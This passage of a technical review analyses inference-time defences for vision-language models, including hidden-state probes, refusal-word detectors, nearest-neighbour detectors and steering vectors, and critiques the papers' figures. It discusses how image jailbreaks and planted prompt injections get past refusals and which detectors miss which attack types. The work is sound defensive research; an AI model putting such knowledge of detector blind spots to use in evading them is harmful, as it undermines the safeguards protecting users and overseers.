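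The best detector that Hua and colleagues built for LLaVA-1.6-7B had an AUROC of 0.986, but at the threshold they chose, it flagged 15.2% of harmless requests. They picked that threshold to maximise a mix of two accuracy measures on data with similar numbers of safe and unsafe requests. For *SALLIE*, Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026) instead chose the threshold that missed the fewest attacks while flagging at most one in 1,000 harmless requests. This method suits a public assistant better, although the false-alarm rate sometimes exceeded that limit on new data.

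### Choosing the layer and the token

To choose which layers to use, Hua and colleagues compared pairs of almost identical prompts, one harmless and one malicious, so that a difference in topic could not explain a difference in hidden states. For each layer they measured how wide a gap a straight boundary could leave between the two groups, how tightly each group clustered, and how far apart the groups' centres were relative to their spread. The middle layers did best, 14 to 16 in LLaVA-1.6-7B and 20 to 22 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

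The best layers to read aren't always in the middle, though the middle is a good place to start looking. In tests by Azov and colleagues, Gemma-3-4B did best with layers 0 to 16 for text and layers 17 to 33 for images. SmolVLM2-2.2B did best with layers from the second half of the network for both. A builder therefore has to search for the best layers again for each model, and probably for each kind of input.

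Detectors usually read the hidden state of the prompt's last token, because that token can draw on everything before it. The alternative is to average the hidden states of all the tokens, which dilutes a danger that shows up in only a few of them. When Azov and colleagues' detector used averaging on text, it flagged more than 80% of harmless requests with both models they tried. On images with Gemma-3-4B, averaging did slightly better than the last token and caught 76% of one group of attacks that the last token had missed completely.

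### Removing attention heads one at a time

Wang and colleagues designed SASA (Self-Aware Safety Augmentation) after looking for the parts of the network that produce refusals. They studied attention heads, the units within each layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.

They first recorded the model's final-layer states for 100 harmful MM-SafetyBench requests that it had refused, and used singular value decomposition to find the dominant direction in which these states vary. They then removed one head, recorded the states again and measured the angle between the old and new dominant directions. A large angle meant that the head mattered. After repeating this for every head, they did the same with 100 harmless questions about photographs and dropped any head that also ranked high there. Most of the remaining heads were in the earlier layers.

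Removing the top five heads raised attack success by 59 percentage points on LLaVA-1.5-7B and 67 points on MiniGPT-v2-7B. These figures cover only requests that the models had initially refused. Such requests were rare, since 97.86% of MM-SafetyBench attacks succeeded against the unprotected LLaVA-1.5-7B. Wang and colleagues give the average rise as 47 points. If that average covers the three models in their main tests, the rise on Qwen-VL-7B was only about 15 points. They also don't report the effect of removing five other early heads at random, which would show how much of the rise comes simply from disturbing the early layers.

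Next, they plotted the last token's hidden states to see where the model separates harmful inputs from harmless ones. They used t-SNE, which maps long vectors to two dimensions while trying to keep similar ones close together. In MiniGPT-v2-7B, harmful and harmless inputs were mixed in the early layers, formed separate clusters around layer 15 and mixed again in the later layers.

Wang and colleagues argue from these two findings that the safety check comes too early. The layers that could trigger a refusal run before the model has interpreted the input, and the later layers mainly put an answer into words.

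### Carrying layer 15 back to layer 13

SASA tries to fix this order by giving an earlier layer information from a later one. In LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-v2-7B the source is layer 15, after which the vectors increasingly translate into readable words. The target is layer 13, the nearest earlier layer with safety-related heads. For each token, SASA replaces the layer-13 state with:

new h₁₃ = [(h₁₃ · h₁₅) / (h₁₅ · h₁₅)] × h₁₅

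The dot stands for multiplying two vectors number by number and adding up the results. Suppose a token's state is (3, 1) at layer 13 and (2, 4) at layer 15. Then:

- h₁₃ · h₁₅ = 3×2 + 1×4 = 10
- h₁₅ · h₁₅ = 2×2 + 4×4 = 20
- new h₁₃ = (10/20) × (2, 4) = (1, 2)

The new state points in the same direction as the layer-15 state, and layer 13 determines only its length. The part of the old state at right angles to the layer-15 state, here (2, −1), is lost. The length of the layer-15 state has no effect, so doubling that state to (4, 8) would still give (1, 2).

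The model then processes the new states from layer 14 to the end. A logistic regression probe takes as input the scores the model gives to every possible first token of its answer. If the probe's output is above 0.5, the system refuses before the model writes anything.

The layer-15 states haven't been computed yet when layer 13 runs, so the model has to run as far as layer 15, go back, replace the layer-13 states and run layers 14 and 15 again. In a network of 32 layers, that means at least 34 layer runs instead of 32. Wang and colleagues' pseudocode gives the projection as a single step and doesn't explain how to obtain the layer-15 states first. They plot SASA against other methods by amount of computation but report no running time.

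### How much the projection adds

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, SASA reduced the attack success rate from 97.86% to 0.64% on MM-SafetyBench, from 93.40% to 5.25% on VLGuard, and from 95.20% to zero on FigStep. Fine-tuning the model for safety reduced it further on VLGuard, to 0.40%, but less on MM-SafetyBench, to 3.93%. SASA barely changed the model's scores on harmless questions.

Wang and colleagues also trained a plain probe on the same examples, without the projection. The figures below show the percentage of requests that each probe classified correctly for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

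| Test set | Kind of request | Plain probe | SASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench | Harmful | 97.46 | 99.35 |
| VLGuard | Harmful | 59.19 | 94.38 |
| FigStep | Harmful | 95.00 | 100 |
| MM-Vet | Harmless | 87.50 | 96.00 |
| COCO-VQA | Harmless | 100 | 99.60 |
| ScienceQA | Harmless | 100 | 100 |

The projection makes a large difference on VLGuard and a smaller one on MM-Vet. On MM-SafetyBench, the plain probe already catches nearly everything. Blocking what it flags would reduce attack success to about 2.5%, so almost all of the headline improvement comes from adding a trained probe of any kind. The VLGuard gain is much smaller on the other two models, at 2.6 points for MiniGPT-v2-7B and 8.5 for Qwen-VL-7B.

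The table also shows where the protected model's results come from. SASA's probe missed 5.62% of harmful VLGuard requests, and the unprotected model answered 93.40% of them. Multiplying the two gives 5.25%, the reported attack success. Similarly, the reported MM-Vet score of 20.26 is 96.00% of the original 21.10. All 18 main results for the three models fit this pattern, so Wang and colleagues appear to have calculated them instead of running the protected system from start to finish. The calculation assumes that the requests the probe misses are no more likely to succeed than the rest.

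It also assumes that the unaltered model answers any request the probe lets through. Such a system has to finish both the original pass and the altered one, which takes 50 layer runs instead of 34.

Wang and colleagues found that the two kinds of input separate best around layer 15, but their plain probe reads the model's final output. They did not test a probe that reads layer 15 directly, which would be a useful comparison because it would need no projection and no second run through any layer. Hua and colleagues' strong results from layer 16 of LLaVA-1.6-7B suggest that such a probe might do just as well, although their detector is more elaborate than a linear probe and they used different tests.

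### Small training sets and transfer

SASA's probe needs little data. For the main results, Wang and colleagues trained it on 330 examples: 130 from MM-SafetyBench, 40 from VLGuard, 10 from FigStep and 50 from each of the three harmless sets. When they halved the number of harmful examples per category, attack success on VLGuard roughly doubled for LLaVA-1.5-7B, to 10.47%.

All 330 examples came from the same collections as the test questions. The harmful pictures in MM-SafetyBench and FigStep often contain typed phrases, while COCO-VQA consists of ordinary photographs, so a probe could score well by recognising the style of each collection.

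Two further experiments partly check this. In the first, each harmful set came with harmless examples that looked similar, and SASA's probe had only ten training examples. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, it classified 97.48% of the MM-SafetyBench-style requests correctly, compared with 97.04% for the plain probe. On VLGuard, the figures were 96.47% and 90.30%.

The 90.30% is misleading because the plain probe's AUROC on that test was 0.50, no better than guessing. Its other scores match those of a probe that labels every request unsafe, on a test set where 90.3% of requests are unsafe. Such a probe would block every attack but also refuse every harmless request. Yet the paper lists a 9.06% attack success rate for the plain probe, apparently because the calculation counted wrongly refused harmless requests as successful attacks.

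The second experiment tested probes on a different dataset from their training set. Probes trained on VLGuard classified more than 80% of the MM-SafetyBench requests correctly on all three models. That is decent transfer, but far below the 95% or more that probes trained on MM-SafetyBench itself achieved. On FigStep, transferred probes scored 100% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-v2-7B, but FigStep contains only harmful requests, so a probe that flags everything would also score 100%.

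### Looking for words of refusal

*HiddenDetect* checks the model's hidden states for signs of a refusal, even if the model would go on to answer, and it needs no trained classifier. Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025) first collected words that models use when they refuse harmful requests about images, then added related words that appeared among the five highest-scoring tokens at any layer. The final list has 20 entries, including "sorry", "illegal", "deadly" and "warning".

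At each layer, HiddenDetect takes the last token's hidden state and applies the step that the model normally uses only at the end, which turns a hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. It compares these scores with a refusal vector that has a 1 for each word on the list and a 0 for every other token:

refusal strength at a layer = cos(vocabulary scores, refusal vector)

The result is high when the listed words account for a large part of the scores. To find the most useful layers, Jiang and colleagues ran six safe and six unsafe prompts and compared the average refusal strength of the two groups. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, they kept layers 16 to 29. HiddenDetect's final score is the area under the curve of refusal strength across these layers. For three layers with strengths of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, the area is (0.1 + 0.3)/2 + (0.3 + 0.2)/2 = 0.45.

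On LLaVA-1.6-7B, HiddenDetect reached an AUROC of 0.997 on MM-SafetyBench and 0.846 on FigStep images, with harmless cases taken from MM-Vet. Its average AUROC over four tests, two of them text-only, was 0.922 on LLaVA-1.6-7B, 0.903 on CogVLM and 0.826 on Qwen-VL-Chat. In a version with slightly simpler scoring, using all the layers instead of only the selected ones reduced the FigStep result from 0.830 to 0.640.

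Hua and colleagues got weaker results in a similar test on LLaVA, with 0.827 on MM-SafetyBench and 0.577 on FigStep, which is not much better than guessing. HiddenDetect did better on their broader mix of text and image attacks, with 0.901 on LLaVA-1.6-7B and 0.799 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

Azov and colleagues report an even worse result. Their run of HiddenDetect missed all 200 FigStep images and 91% of another group of visual attacks, with no false alarms on harmless images. Part of the problem may be their very strict threshold. They give no AUROC, which would show whether a lower threshold could have helped. They say they used the published code, but they describe the method as measuring distance from harmless reference points, which doesn't match Jiang and colleagues' account.

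A more basic limit of HiddenDetect is that it depends on the model's own tendency to refuse. If the model does not treat serving a mouldy dish as a problem, words such as "warning" are unlikely to score highly. Jiang and colleagues also found that, at the final layer, many malicious requests had lower refusal scores than harmless ones.

### Is the safety check really too early?

HiddenDetect's results complicate Wang and colleagues' explanation that the refusal check runs before the model has understood the image. Jiang and colleagues found the strongest refusal signals in the middle and later layers, and the signals peaked later still when a harmful request came with a generated image. Attacks succeeded more often when the peak came later. They attribute this to the image delaying the refusal signal, which leaves the model few layers in which to act on it.

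Jiang and colleagues also tested whether the later layers affect refusals. They gave LLaVA-1.6-7B harmless requests that contained alarming words and increased the weights of layers 16 to 29 by 10%. Refusals rose from 33 to 47, which suggests that the early layers alone do not determine whether the model refuses.

Both accounts can be partly right. Removing early heads can stop a refusal even if it forms much later, because later layers depend on what those heads pass on. Wang and colleagues' experiment shows that some early heads are necessary for refusals on the requests they tested, but not that the refusals form there.

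Their other results also fit the explanation only loosely. Harmful and harmless inputs look mixed on the map of the last layer, but a plain probe on the model's output still identified 97.46% of harmful MM-SafetyBench requests, so the distinction was still present. In Qwen-VL-7B, projecting from layer 7 back to layer 6 beat the plain probe on both VLGuard and MM-Vet, even though layer 7 comes long before layer 18, where Wang and colleagues place the model's understanding of the input. Some of SASA's benefit must therefore come from something other than returning that understanding to an earlier layer.

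### Comparing a request with stored examples

SALLIE checks a request by comparing its hidden states with stored examples, rather than using a linear probe or a list of refusal words. Azov and colleagues ran about 45,000 harmless and 20,000 malicious inputs through a model and stored the last token's hidden state at each layer. For each new request, SALLIE runs prefill once and finds the most similar stored states at each layer. It scores each layer by the share of those states that came from malicious inputs, then averages the scores over a range of layers.

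Suppose SALLIE uses five neighbours at each of three layers. If four, five and three of the neighbours are malicious, the layer scores are 0.8, 1.0 and 0.6, which average 0.8. With a threshold of 0.65, SALLIE flags the request. It needs no generated text, so it can act before the answer starts.

SALLIE looks for jailbreaks, which are attempts to get past a model's safety training, and prompt injections, which are text planted in an image or document to override the instructions of the application that uses the model. Azov and colleagues tuned SALLIE separately for each of three small models. They tested it on inputs from sources they had kept out of training, except for the text injections and harmless text, which were new examples from a source used in training.

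| Model | Image attacks missed (of 646) | False alarms on images (of 460) | Text attacks missed (of 913) | False alarms on text (of 600) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 0 | 49 | 313 | 3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 189 | 0 | 212 | 36 |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 464 | 0 | 549 | 1 |

SALLIE's results depend heavily on the model that supplies the hidden states. One group of 140 image attacks used malicious text in a layout absent from the training data. SALLIE caught all of them with Phi-3.5-Vision and none with Gemma-3-4B. With SmolVLM2-2.2B, it missed all 200 FigStep images. An average over all attacks would hide these failures, so a builder should check each attack type separately.

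The false alarms also show that a threshold can work poorly on new images. Azov and colleagues set SALLIE's image threshold using 1,000 harmless images from a single source and allowed one false alarm among them. With Phi-3.5-Vision, SALLIE then flagged 49 of 460 harmless images, more than 100 times the allowed rate. On one set of 60 harmless test images, the rate was 37%.

A less tailored setting worked better for the same model. Azov and colleagues reused the layer range and number of neighbours that had worked best for Phi-3.5-Vision and Gemma-3-4B together, and adjusted only the threshold. SALLIE then missed 16 image attacks and raised no false alarms. The other setting had scored higher in their selection procedure, so a builder relying on the same validation data would have picked the worse one.

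They also compared SALLIE with one of Hua and colleagues' detectors, which adds a small trained network before looking for neighbours. On Phi-3.5-Vision, this detector caught more text attacks than SALLIE but flagged 32% of harmless text, compared with 0.5% for SALLIE. On Gemma-3-4B, its results varied sharply with the random starting point of training, with text F1 scores of about 0.95 in two runs and 0.32 in a third. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. SALLIE has no such training step, so the same data and settings always produce the same detector.

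### What a score tells a reviewer

A probe score of 0.9 means that a request's hidden state resembles those of the unsafe training examples more than those of the safe ones. It does not mean a 90% chance of harm, because the score also depends on how common unsafe requests were in training. Unsafe requests made up more than half of SASA's training set but would be rare in most real services.

When attacks are rare, even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. The detector from Hua and colleagues, which has an AUROC of 0.986, caught 97.2% of attacks and flagged 15.2% of harmless requests. If one request in 1,000 were an attack, then out of 100,000 requests it would catch about 97 of the 100 attacks and raise about 15,200 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in 150 would be real.

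The score also doesn't show what caused the alarm. A linear probe adds up thousands of numbers that mean nothing to a person individually, so the reviewer can't tell whether it responded to a weapon, a typed phrase or the style of the picture. HiddenDetect could at least list the refusal words that scored highest, and SALLIE could show the stored examples closest to the request. Neither paper tests whether such clues help a person judge an alarm, and a stored example doesn't show which feature made it similar to the request.

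A high score does not mean that the model will act on the danger. LLaVA-1.5-7B complied with nearly all the MM-SafetyBench requests that a plain probe on its own output could identify as harmful. The probe found a difference between harmful and harmless inputs, but the model may not have used that difference when it wrote its answer.

For the spoiled dish, a probe on the last token at least has the information it needs from both the picture and the request. Whether it learns to combine the two depends on its training examples. To teach this, a builder should pair the same picture with a safe and an unsafe request, and the same request with a safe and an unsafe picture, so that the label can't be predicted from the picture or the wording alone.

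## Shifting hidden states back towards refusal

A probe can find signs of danger in a model's hidden states even when the model goes on to answer. Steering changes those states while the model runs, so that the model itself refuses. CMRM, VLM-Guard, ShiftDC, SafeSteer and MARS all do this by adding or removing a vector, and differ mainly in where the vector comes from.

### Averages and directions

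Steering with averages usually takes three steps:

1. Run the model on two sets of inputs that differ in one respect, such as typed requests that it refuses and typed requests that it answers. Save the last token's hidden state at one layer each time.
2. Average each set and subtract one average from the other. The resulting vector points from one kind of input towards the other and is called a direction.
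3. When a new request arrives, add the direction to the hidden state at that layer, or remove it, and let the remaining layers run as usual.

Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers. The typed requests that the model refuses average (−2, 2), and the ones it answers average (2, 2). The refusal direction is (−2, 2) − (2, 2) = (−4, 0). Only the first number separates the two groups, and the border between them lies halfway, where the first number is 0.

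Now suppose that attaching a photo adds (3, 3) to any request. A harmful request at (−2, 2) moves to (1, 5), which is on the side where the model answers. Adding half of the refusal direction gives (1, 5) + (−2, 0) = (−1, 5), and the model refuses again. A harmless request with a photo starts at (5, 5) and moves to (3, 5), so the model still answers it. Adding one and a half times the refusal direction instead moves the harmless request to (−1, 5), and the model refuses that too.

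The second number represents everything else the model has encoded about the input, including what the photo shows, and good steering doesn't change it. Avoiding such changes is harder in a real model, where the direction spreads over thousands of numbers and has no label. Other methods instead steer with concepts that a person can name.

### CMRM: undoing the effect of an image

CMRM, short for Cross-Modality Representation Manipulation, compares the same request with and without a meaningless image. In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) first measured how much images affect safety. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 61.53% of the harmful requests in VLSafe with their pictures and to 1.91% with only the text. With a blank image the rate was still 56.87%, so most of the increase came from having an image at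 all.

CMRM therefore estimates the effect of an empty image and takes it away:

new state = state with the image + α × (state with text only − state with a meaningless image)

The strength, α, is usually about 1. If a blank image added (3, 1) in the two-number example, CMRM with α = 1 would move the harmful request from (1, 5) to (−2, 4) and leave the rest of the photo's contribution in place.

Both versions of the method change the last token's state at every layer. One computes a new vector for each request. The other shares one vector per layer across all requests and finds it with principal component analysis (PCA), which extracts the main direction in which a set of vectors varies. On VLSafe, the shared vector reduced unsafe answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B to 5.41%, and the vector per request reduced them to 3.15%. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, the rate fell from 31.80% to 4.95% with the shared vector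 and 0.79% with the vector per request. Accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, fell by about two points for the smaller model. For the larger model, it rose by 0.1 points with the shared vector and fell by just under half a point with the vector per request.

The shared vector also reduces unsafe answers to requests outside the dataset used to compute it. When Liu and colleagues computed it from VLSafe alone, LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate of unsafe answers to a separate set of jailbreak prompts fell from 21.52% to 6.06%.

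Anyone implementing CMRM should check the sign of the shift. The formula above adds the difference between the text-only state and the blank-image state, but the paper's later formula subtracts it, which would push the state further from text. PCA can also get the shift wrong, because the direction it returns can point either way and because standard PCA first subtracts the average difference, which is the shift CMRM needs. Using the plain average of the differences avoids both problems with PCA.

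A bigger limitation is that both test sets pair harmful written requests with harmless pictures. CMRM restores refusals that the language model would have given to the text alone. The question "how do I serve this dish?" is harmless as text, so moving its hidden state closer to the text-only version adds nothing that would prompt a warning about mould in the picture.

### VLM-Guard: a direction from typed requests

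*VLM-Guard* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which has the same first author as CMRM, measures the effect of harmfulness on hidden states instead of the effect of an image. It pairs 64 harmful typed questions with 64 harmless ones, all beginning "How to", and subtracts the hidden states of one question from those of the other in each pair. Singular value decomposition then gives the few directions in which the pairs differ most.

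The paper describes two ways of using these directions. With a single direction v of length 1, the first removes the part of the hidden state h that lies along it:

new h = h − (h·v) × v

The second acts only if h·v is positive, meaning that the request looks harmful, and then strengthens that part:

new h = h + α × (h·v) × v

When α is positive, the two formulas have opposite effects, because the first removes the component along v and the second strengthens it. At α = −1 they are identical. Applying the first and then the second would not help, because nothing along v would be left to strengthen. The text's explanation that VLM-Guard separates harmful requests from harmless ones fits the second formula with a positive α.

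That version has a weakness when the image itself shifts the hidden state. In the two-number example, v is (−1, 0) and the harmful request with a photo is at (1, 5), so h·v is −1. VLM-Guard would leave the state unchanged because the photo has already moved it to the harmless side.

Even so, the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B are good. VLM-Guard cut the attack success rate from 34% to 6% on 100 harmful questions with a blank image, and from 72% to 6% on MM-Harmful Bench, a set of 100 requests that need both the image and the text. A written reminder to respond responsibly did almost as well on MM-Harmful Bench, at 10%, but barely helped with the blank images, where attacks still succeeded 32% of the time. The main results cover attacks and fluency, so they don't show how often VLM-Guard refuses harmless requests.

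### ShiftDC: removing only the part that concerns safety

CMRM removes everything that a blank image adds, including parts that may help the model handle pictures. ShiftDC is meant to be more selective. It is based on Zou and colleagues' finding that images make requests look safer to the model. They trained a classifier on the hidden states of typed requests and applied it to requests with images. It classified about 95% of the safe requests as safe, but also about 70% of the unsafe ones. When the model answered a harmful request, the shift in its hidden states was more closely aligned with the "safe" direction (cosine similarity above 0.7) than when it refused (below 0.2).

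ShiftDC first computes a safety direction s, the average state of harmless typed requests minus that of harmful ones. For each new request, the model writes a caption of the image and processes the request again with the caption in its place. The difference between the two versions is the shift m, and ShiftDC removes the part of it that lies along s:

m = state with the image − state with the caption

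new state = state with the image − [(m·s) / (s·s)] × s

In the example, s is (4, 0) and the shift m is (1, 5) − (−2, 2) = (3, 3). Then m·s = 12 and s·s = 16, so ShiftDC subtracts 0.75 × (4, 0) = (3, 0) from (1, 5) and gets (−2, 5). The second number, which holds information about the photo, is unchanged.

Under the formula, the new state always has the same position along s as the captioned version. ShiftDC therefore takes its measure of danger from the caption and everything else from the image. If the caption of the spoiled dish mentions mould, that could prompt a warning, but if it doesn't, ShiftDC removes any extra sign of danger that the model had picked up from the image.

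Zou and colleagues measured attack success by checking responses for refusal phrases. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, ShiftDC reduced the attack success rate from 70.5% to 43.6% on MM-SafetyBench images with a harmful phrase written underneath, and from 62.4% to 8.5% on FigStep. ECSO, which answers from the caption alone, reduced the rates to 48.8% and 9.7%. ShiftDC is only slightly safer than ECSO by this measure, but it better preserves the model's ability to answer questions about images. On MM-Vet, a set of open-ended questions about images, the unprotected model scored 30.5, ShiftDC 30.4 and ECSO 25.4.

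The 43.6% should also be compared with the model's text-only result. LLaVA-1.5-7B failed to refuse 49.2% of the same requests when they were given as text, so a method that brings refusal back to its text-only level can't be expected to do much better than that.

### SafeSteer: a direction for each request

Zeng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSteer*, argue that a single average blurs together the many different ways in which requests can be harmful. SafeSteer instead computes a direction for each request by comparing the model's state with and without a safety prefix such as "As an AI assistant":

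raw vector = state with the prefix − state without it

To reduce noise, the researchers collect such vectors from many harmful and harmless requests in advance and use singular value decomposition to find the few directions that matter most. Together these directions form what they call the safety subspace. SafeSteer splits each new raw vector into a part inside the subspace and a remainder, then enlarges the first and shrinks the second:

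final vector = (a number above 1) × part inside + (a number from 0 up to 1) × remainder

A small trained classifier reads the last few layers and estimates the probability p that the request is harmful. This sets the strength and the sign:

α = maximum strength × (2p − 1)

new h = h + α × (length of h) × (final vector / its length)

With a maximum strength of 0.2 and p = 0.9, α is 0.16, so SafeSteer moves the state by 16% of its length towards caution and starts the answer with the safety prefix. At p = 0.5, it does nothing. At p = 0.1, α is −0.16, and SafeSteer moves the state the same distance away from caution, which is meant to make harmless answers more informative.

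That last feature makes the classifier's mistakes more harmful. If the classifier takes the question about the spoiled dish for ordinary kitchen talk, SafeSteer will make a warning less likely than it would be with no defence at all. Setting α to zero whenever it would be negative removes this risk, but also removes any benefit that reverse steering brings to harmless answers.

The tests used 40 requests about illegal activity, each in eight forms, one with a blank image and seven attacks. SafeSteer reduced the average attack success rate across the eight forms from 62.8% to 5.9% on LLaVA-1.5, or 19 successes in 320 attempts. With ETA, the method that picks an answer sentence by sentence, the rate was 20.0%. On Qwen2.5-VL, SafeSteer reduced it from 24.4% to 3.7%. SafeSteer's results reflect the combined effect of its classifier, prefix and vector. ETA's short prefix on its own removed about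 a third of LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe answers on SPA-VL, so the subspace accounts for only part of SafeSteer's improvement.

### MARS: correcting for the image first

Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering (MARS) derives its refusal direction from text alone, so developers don't need to collect dangerous images. In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) averaged a model's hidden states for harmful text requests it refused, then subtracted the average for harmless requests it answered.

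Strengthening the refusal direction in requests with images made the models refuse more unsafe images, but also many safe ones. At layer 10 of Gemma-3-4B, steering made the model refuse 96.4% of safe images. The hidden states of safe and unsafe images already pointed towards refusal, so steering pushed both further that way.

This seems to contradict ShiftDC's premise that images make requests look safer. The conflict may come partly from different measurements, since Zou and colleagues measured how a state moves when an image replaces its caption, while D'Incà and colleagues measured where image states lie relative to zero. The teams also used different models, with one testing LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B and the other testing newer models. A builder would need to measure a new model to know which way, if either, images push it.

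MARS corrects for the image before checking whether to steer. It runs the model on pictures of random colours, averages the hidden states and subtracts that average from each new state. If the hidden states for the coloured pictures average (3, 3) in the two-number example, the harmful request at (1, 5) becomes (−2, 2) and the harmless one at (5, 5) becomes (2, 2). These are the values they would have had without photos. MARS then steers the harmful request, which VLM-Guard's check would have missed, and does not steer the harmless one.

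The step size depends on the distance r from the corrected state to the nearer of the two text averages, refused or answered. The published formulas simplify to:

new h = h + r × (refusal direction of length 1), if the corrected state points towards refusal; otherwise no change

A state that points only slightly towards refusal therefore gets the same full step as one that points strongly towards it. An unusual input, whose state is far from both averages, gets an even larger step. D'Incà and colleagues choose r to keep the state within its usual range, but for such an input a step of length r may still end far from both averages.

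MARS was tested on ViSU, where the model has to describe safe and unsafe images, and on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with pictures. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Unsafe images refused, before → after | Safe images refused, after | MMMU accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 18.2 → 43.3 | 1.3 | 39.8 → 39.8 |
| Molmo2-8B | 0.2 → 68.1 | 7.3 | 50.1 → 50.1 |
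| InternVL3.5-8B | 11.2 → 70.4 | 10.3 | 51.3 → 51.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 14.2 → 78.5 | 2.2 | 50.8 → 50.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 22.9 → 51.1 | 0.6 | 50.8 → 38.2 |

Text-only directions carry over to images to some extent. They also carry over to video, at least in Qwen3-VL-8B, where refusals of a video attack rose from 28.8% to 88.2%. In InternVL3.5-8B, refusals rose only from 4.7% to 11.9%.

Qwen3.5-9B lost 12.6 points on MMMU, a serious drop even though the paper describes the model's over-refusal as modest. The model refused only 0.6% of safe images on ViSU, so a builder who tested for over-refusal with captions alone would miss the problem.

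D'Incà and colleagues compared MARS with SASA, which trains a probe on labelled examples. With Gemma-3-4B, SASA refused 90.0% of unsafe images but also 71.1% of safe ones. With Qwen3-VL-8B, it refused only 20.1% of unsafe images. MARS was more consistent across models, probably because it has no classifier that can overfit to the style of its training images.

On ViSU, a model scores higher when it refuses to describe an unsafe image. That may suit pornography or gore, but a helpful model should describe the spoiled dish. The benchmark never pairs the same image with both a safe and an unsafe request, so it can't show whether MARS would distinguish between the two requests.

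### Testing against random vectors

Any large change to a hidden state can disrupt a model, and a disrupted model may give fewer harmful answers for no interesting reason. Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, checked for this by comparing each direction with a random vector of the same length. They tested five interventions on five models, at three layers in each:

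- Subtracting the average image shift, the difference between a request with a harmless image and the same request without one.
- Subtracting a "CMRM-like" direction.
- Subtracting a "ShiftDC-like" direction.
- Telling the model in words to ignore the image.
- Subtracting a random vector.

The best-known result comes from layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B. The model refused 63 harmful requests as plain text, but only 10 of them (15.9%) with an attack image attached. Subtracting the average image shift raised this to 39 (61.9%), while the random vector of equal size left it at 10, so the direction of the shift matters. The average image shift also clearly beat the random vector in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and layer, or 11 after correcting for multiple comparisons.

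The size of the effect is much less certain. In a second run on the same model and layer, the refusal rate with the image shift removed was 0.349, compared with 0.619 in the first. A third measurement, on 40 requests, gave 0.325. Yin and colleagues explain that the second run included requests they had used to compute the direction, but that would normally make a method look better, so it doesn't account for the lower figure.

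The second run is the one that compares all five interventions. Averaging its results over the three layers of each model gives these gains in refusal, in percentage points:

| Model | Average image shift | CMRM-like | ShiftDC-like | "Ignore the image" | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 20 | 6 | 30 | 8 | −3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 13 | 14 | 28 | 9 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 16 | 10 | 9 | 32 | −3 |
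| Qwen2-VL-2B | 13 | 19 | 44 | 27 | 0 |
| Pixtral-12B | 47 | 36 | 18 | 57 | −3 |

The ShiftDC-like direction performs best on three of the five models, and a sentence in the prompt beats all the vectors on the other two. That sentence is an emphatic instruction beginning with "[CRITICAL SYSTEM]"; a plain request to ignore the image gained only about 8 points on average.

The instruction doesn't seem to work by making the model ignore the image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 73.5% of a set of picture questions correctly with or without the instruction, but only 26.5% when there was no picture. The instruction's stern tone may instead have made the model more cautious.

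Yin and colleagues recommend the average image shift for Pixtral-12B because the instruction lowered the model's accuracy by four points, or four questions out of 98, on a set about Chinese culture. On 190 English questions, the instruction did not lower accuracy, while removing the image shift lowered it by 2.6 points at one of the three layers. The average image shift and the CMRM-like direction have identical accuracy scores in all 15 combinations on both question sets, although the two vectors differ substantially. Until someone explains this, the accuracy figures for the CMRM-like direction are best set aside.

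### When a language model counts the refusals

The audit counted refusals by searching for set phrases at the start of each answer. When Yin and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judge the answers instead, the gain from removing the image shift, averaged over the 15 combinations, fell from 0.41 to 0.08.

Before any steering, the models refused or deflected 81% to 95% of the requests by the judge's labels, compared with 11% to 32% by the phrase count. The two methods agreed on only 43% of the labels.

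By the judge's count, the image shift still beat the random vector in 13 of 15 combinations, and the random vector still had no effect. But if the judge is right, much of the apparent gain comes from turning vague deflections into explicit refusals, which does little for safety. The judge could also be too generous, accepting answers that start with a caution and then help. People would have to read a sample of the answers to settle this, and any builder who reports a refusal rate should also read a sample.

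### Does the direction encode harm, or only an image?

Harmless and harmful images move the hidden state in nearly the same direction. In the audit, the cosine similarity between the two average shifts ranged from 0.75 to 0.99, and it was 0.95 at layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B. Yin and colleagues conclude that the direction mostly records that an image is present. CMRM's blank-image results and the audit's success in restoring refusals with a direction computed only from harmless images are consistent with this.

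They also suggest that attack images push the state further along the same line, so the size of the shift reveals harm. Their probes give this little support. A score based only on the position along the line separated attack images from harmless ones with an average AUROC of 0.66, and in two combinations it did worse than guessing. Probes that used the whole hidden state averaged 0.988, and removing the line from the state changed this by less than 0.01. Most of the information that distinguishes attack images must therefore lie elsewhere in the state, although some of it may concern their style rather than their danger.

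The image direction overlaps with the direction that separates refused from answered typed requests. Their cosine similarity averages 0.35, against about 0.02 for random vectors, and is positive in all 15 combinations. This overlap could explain why removing the image direction brings refusals back. Part of what an image adds would then lie along the direction between refusing and complying, and removing it would let the model respond to harm it already detects.

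In the audit, the researchers kept only requests that the model refused without an image, so the harm was always visible in the text. Images of a fresh dish and a spoiled one would probably shift the hidden state in almost the same direction, and subtracting the average shift would apply the same correction to both. The model would then have to recognise the mould from what remains and treat it as a reason for caution. Neither CMRM nor the audit tests whether it does.

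### Are the "CMRM-like" and "ShiftDC-like" directions the real ones?

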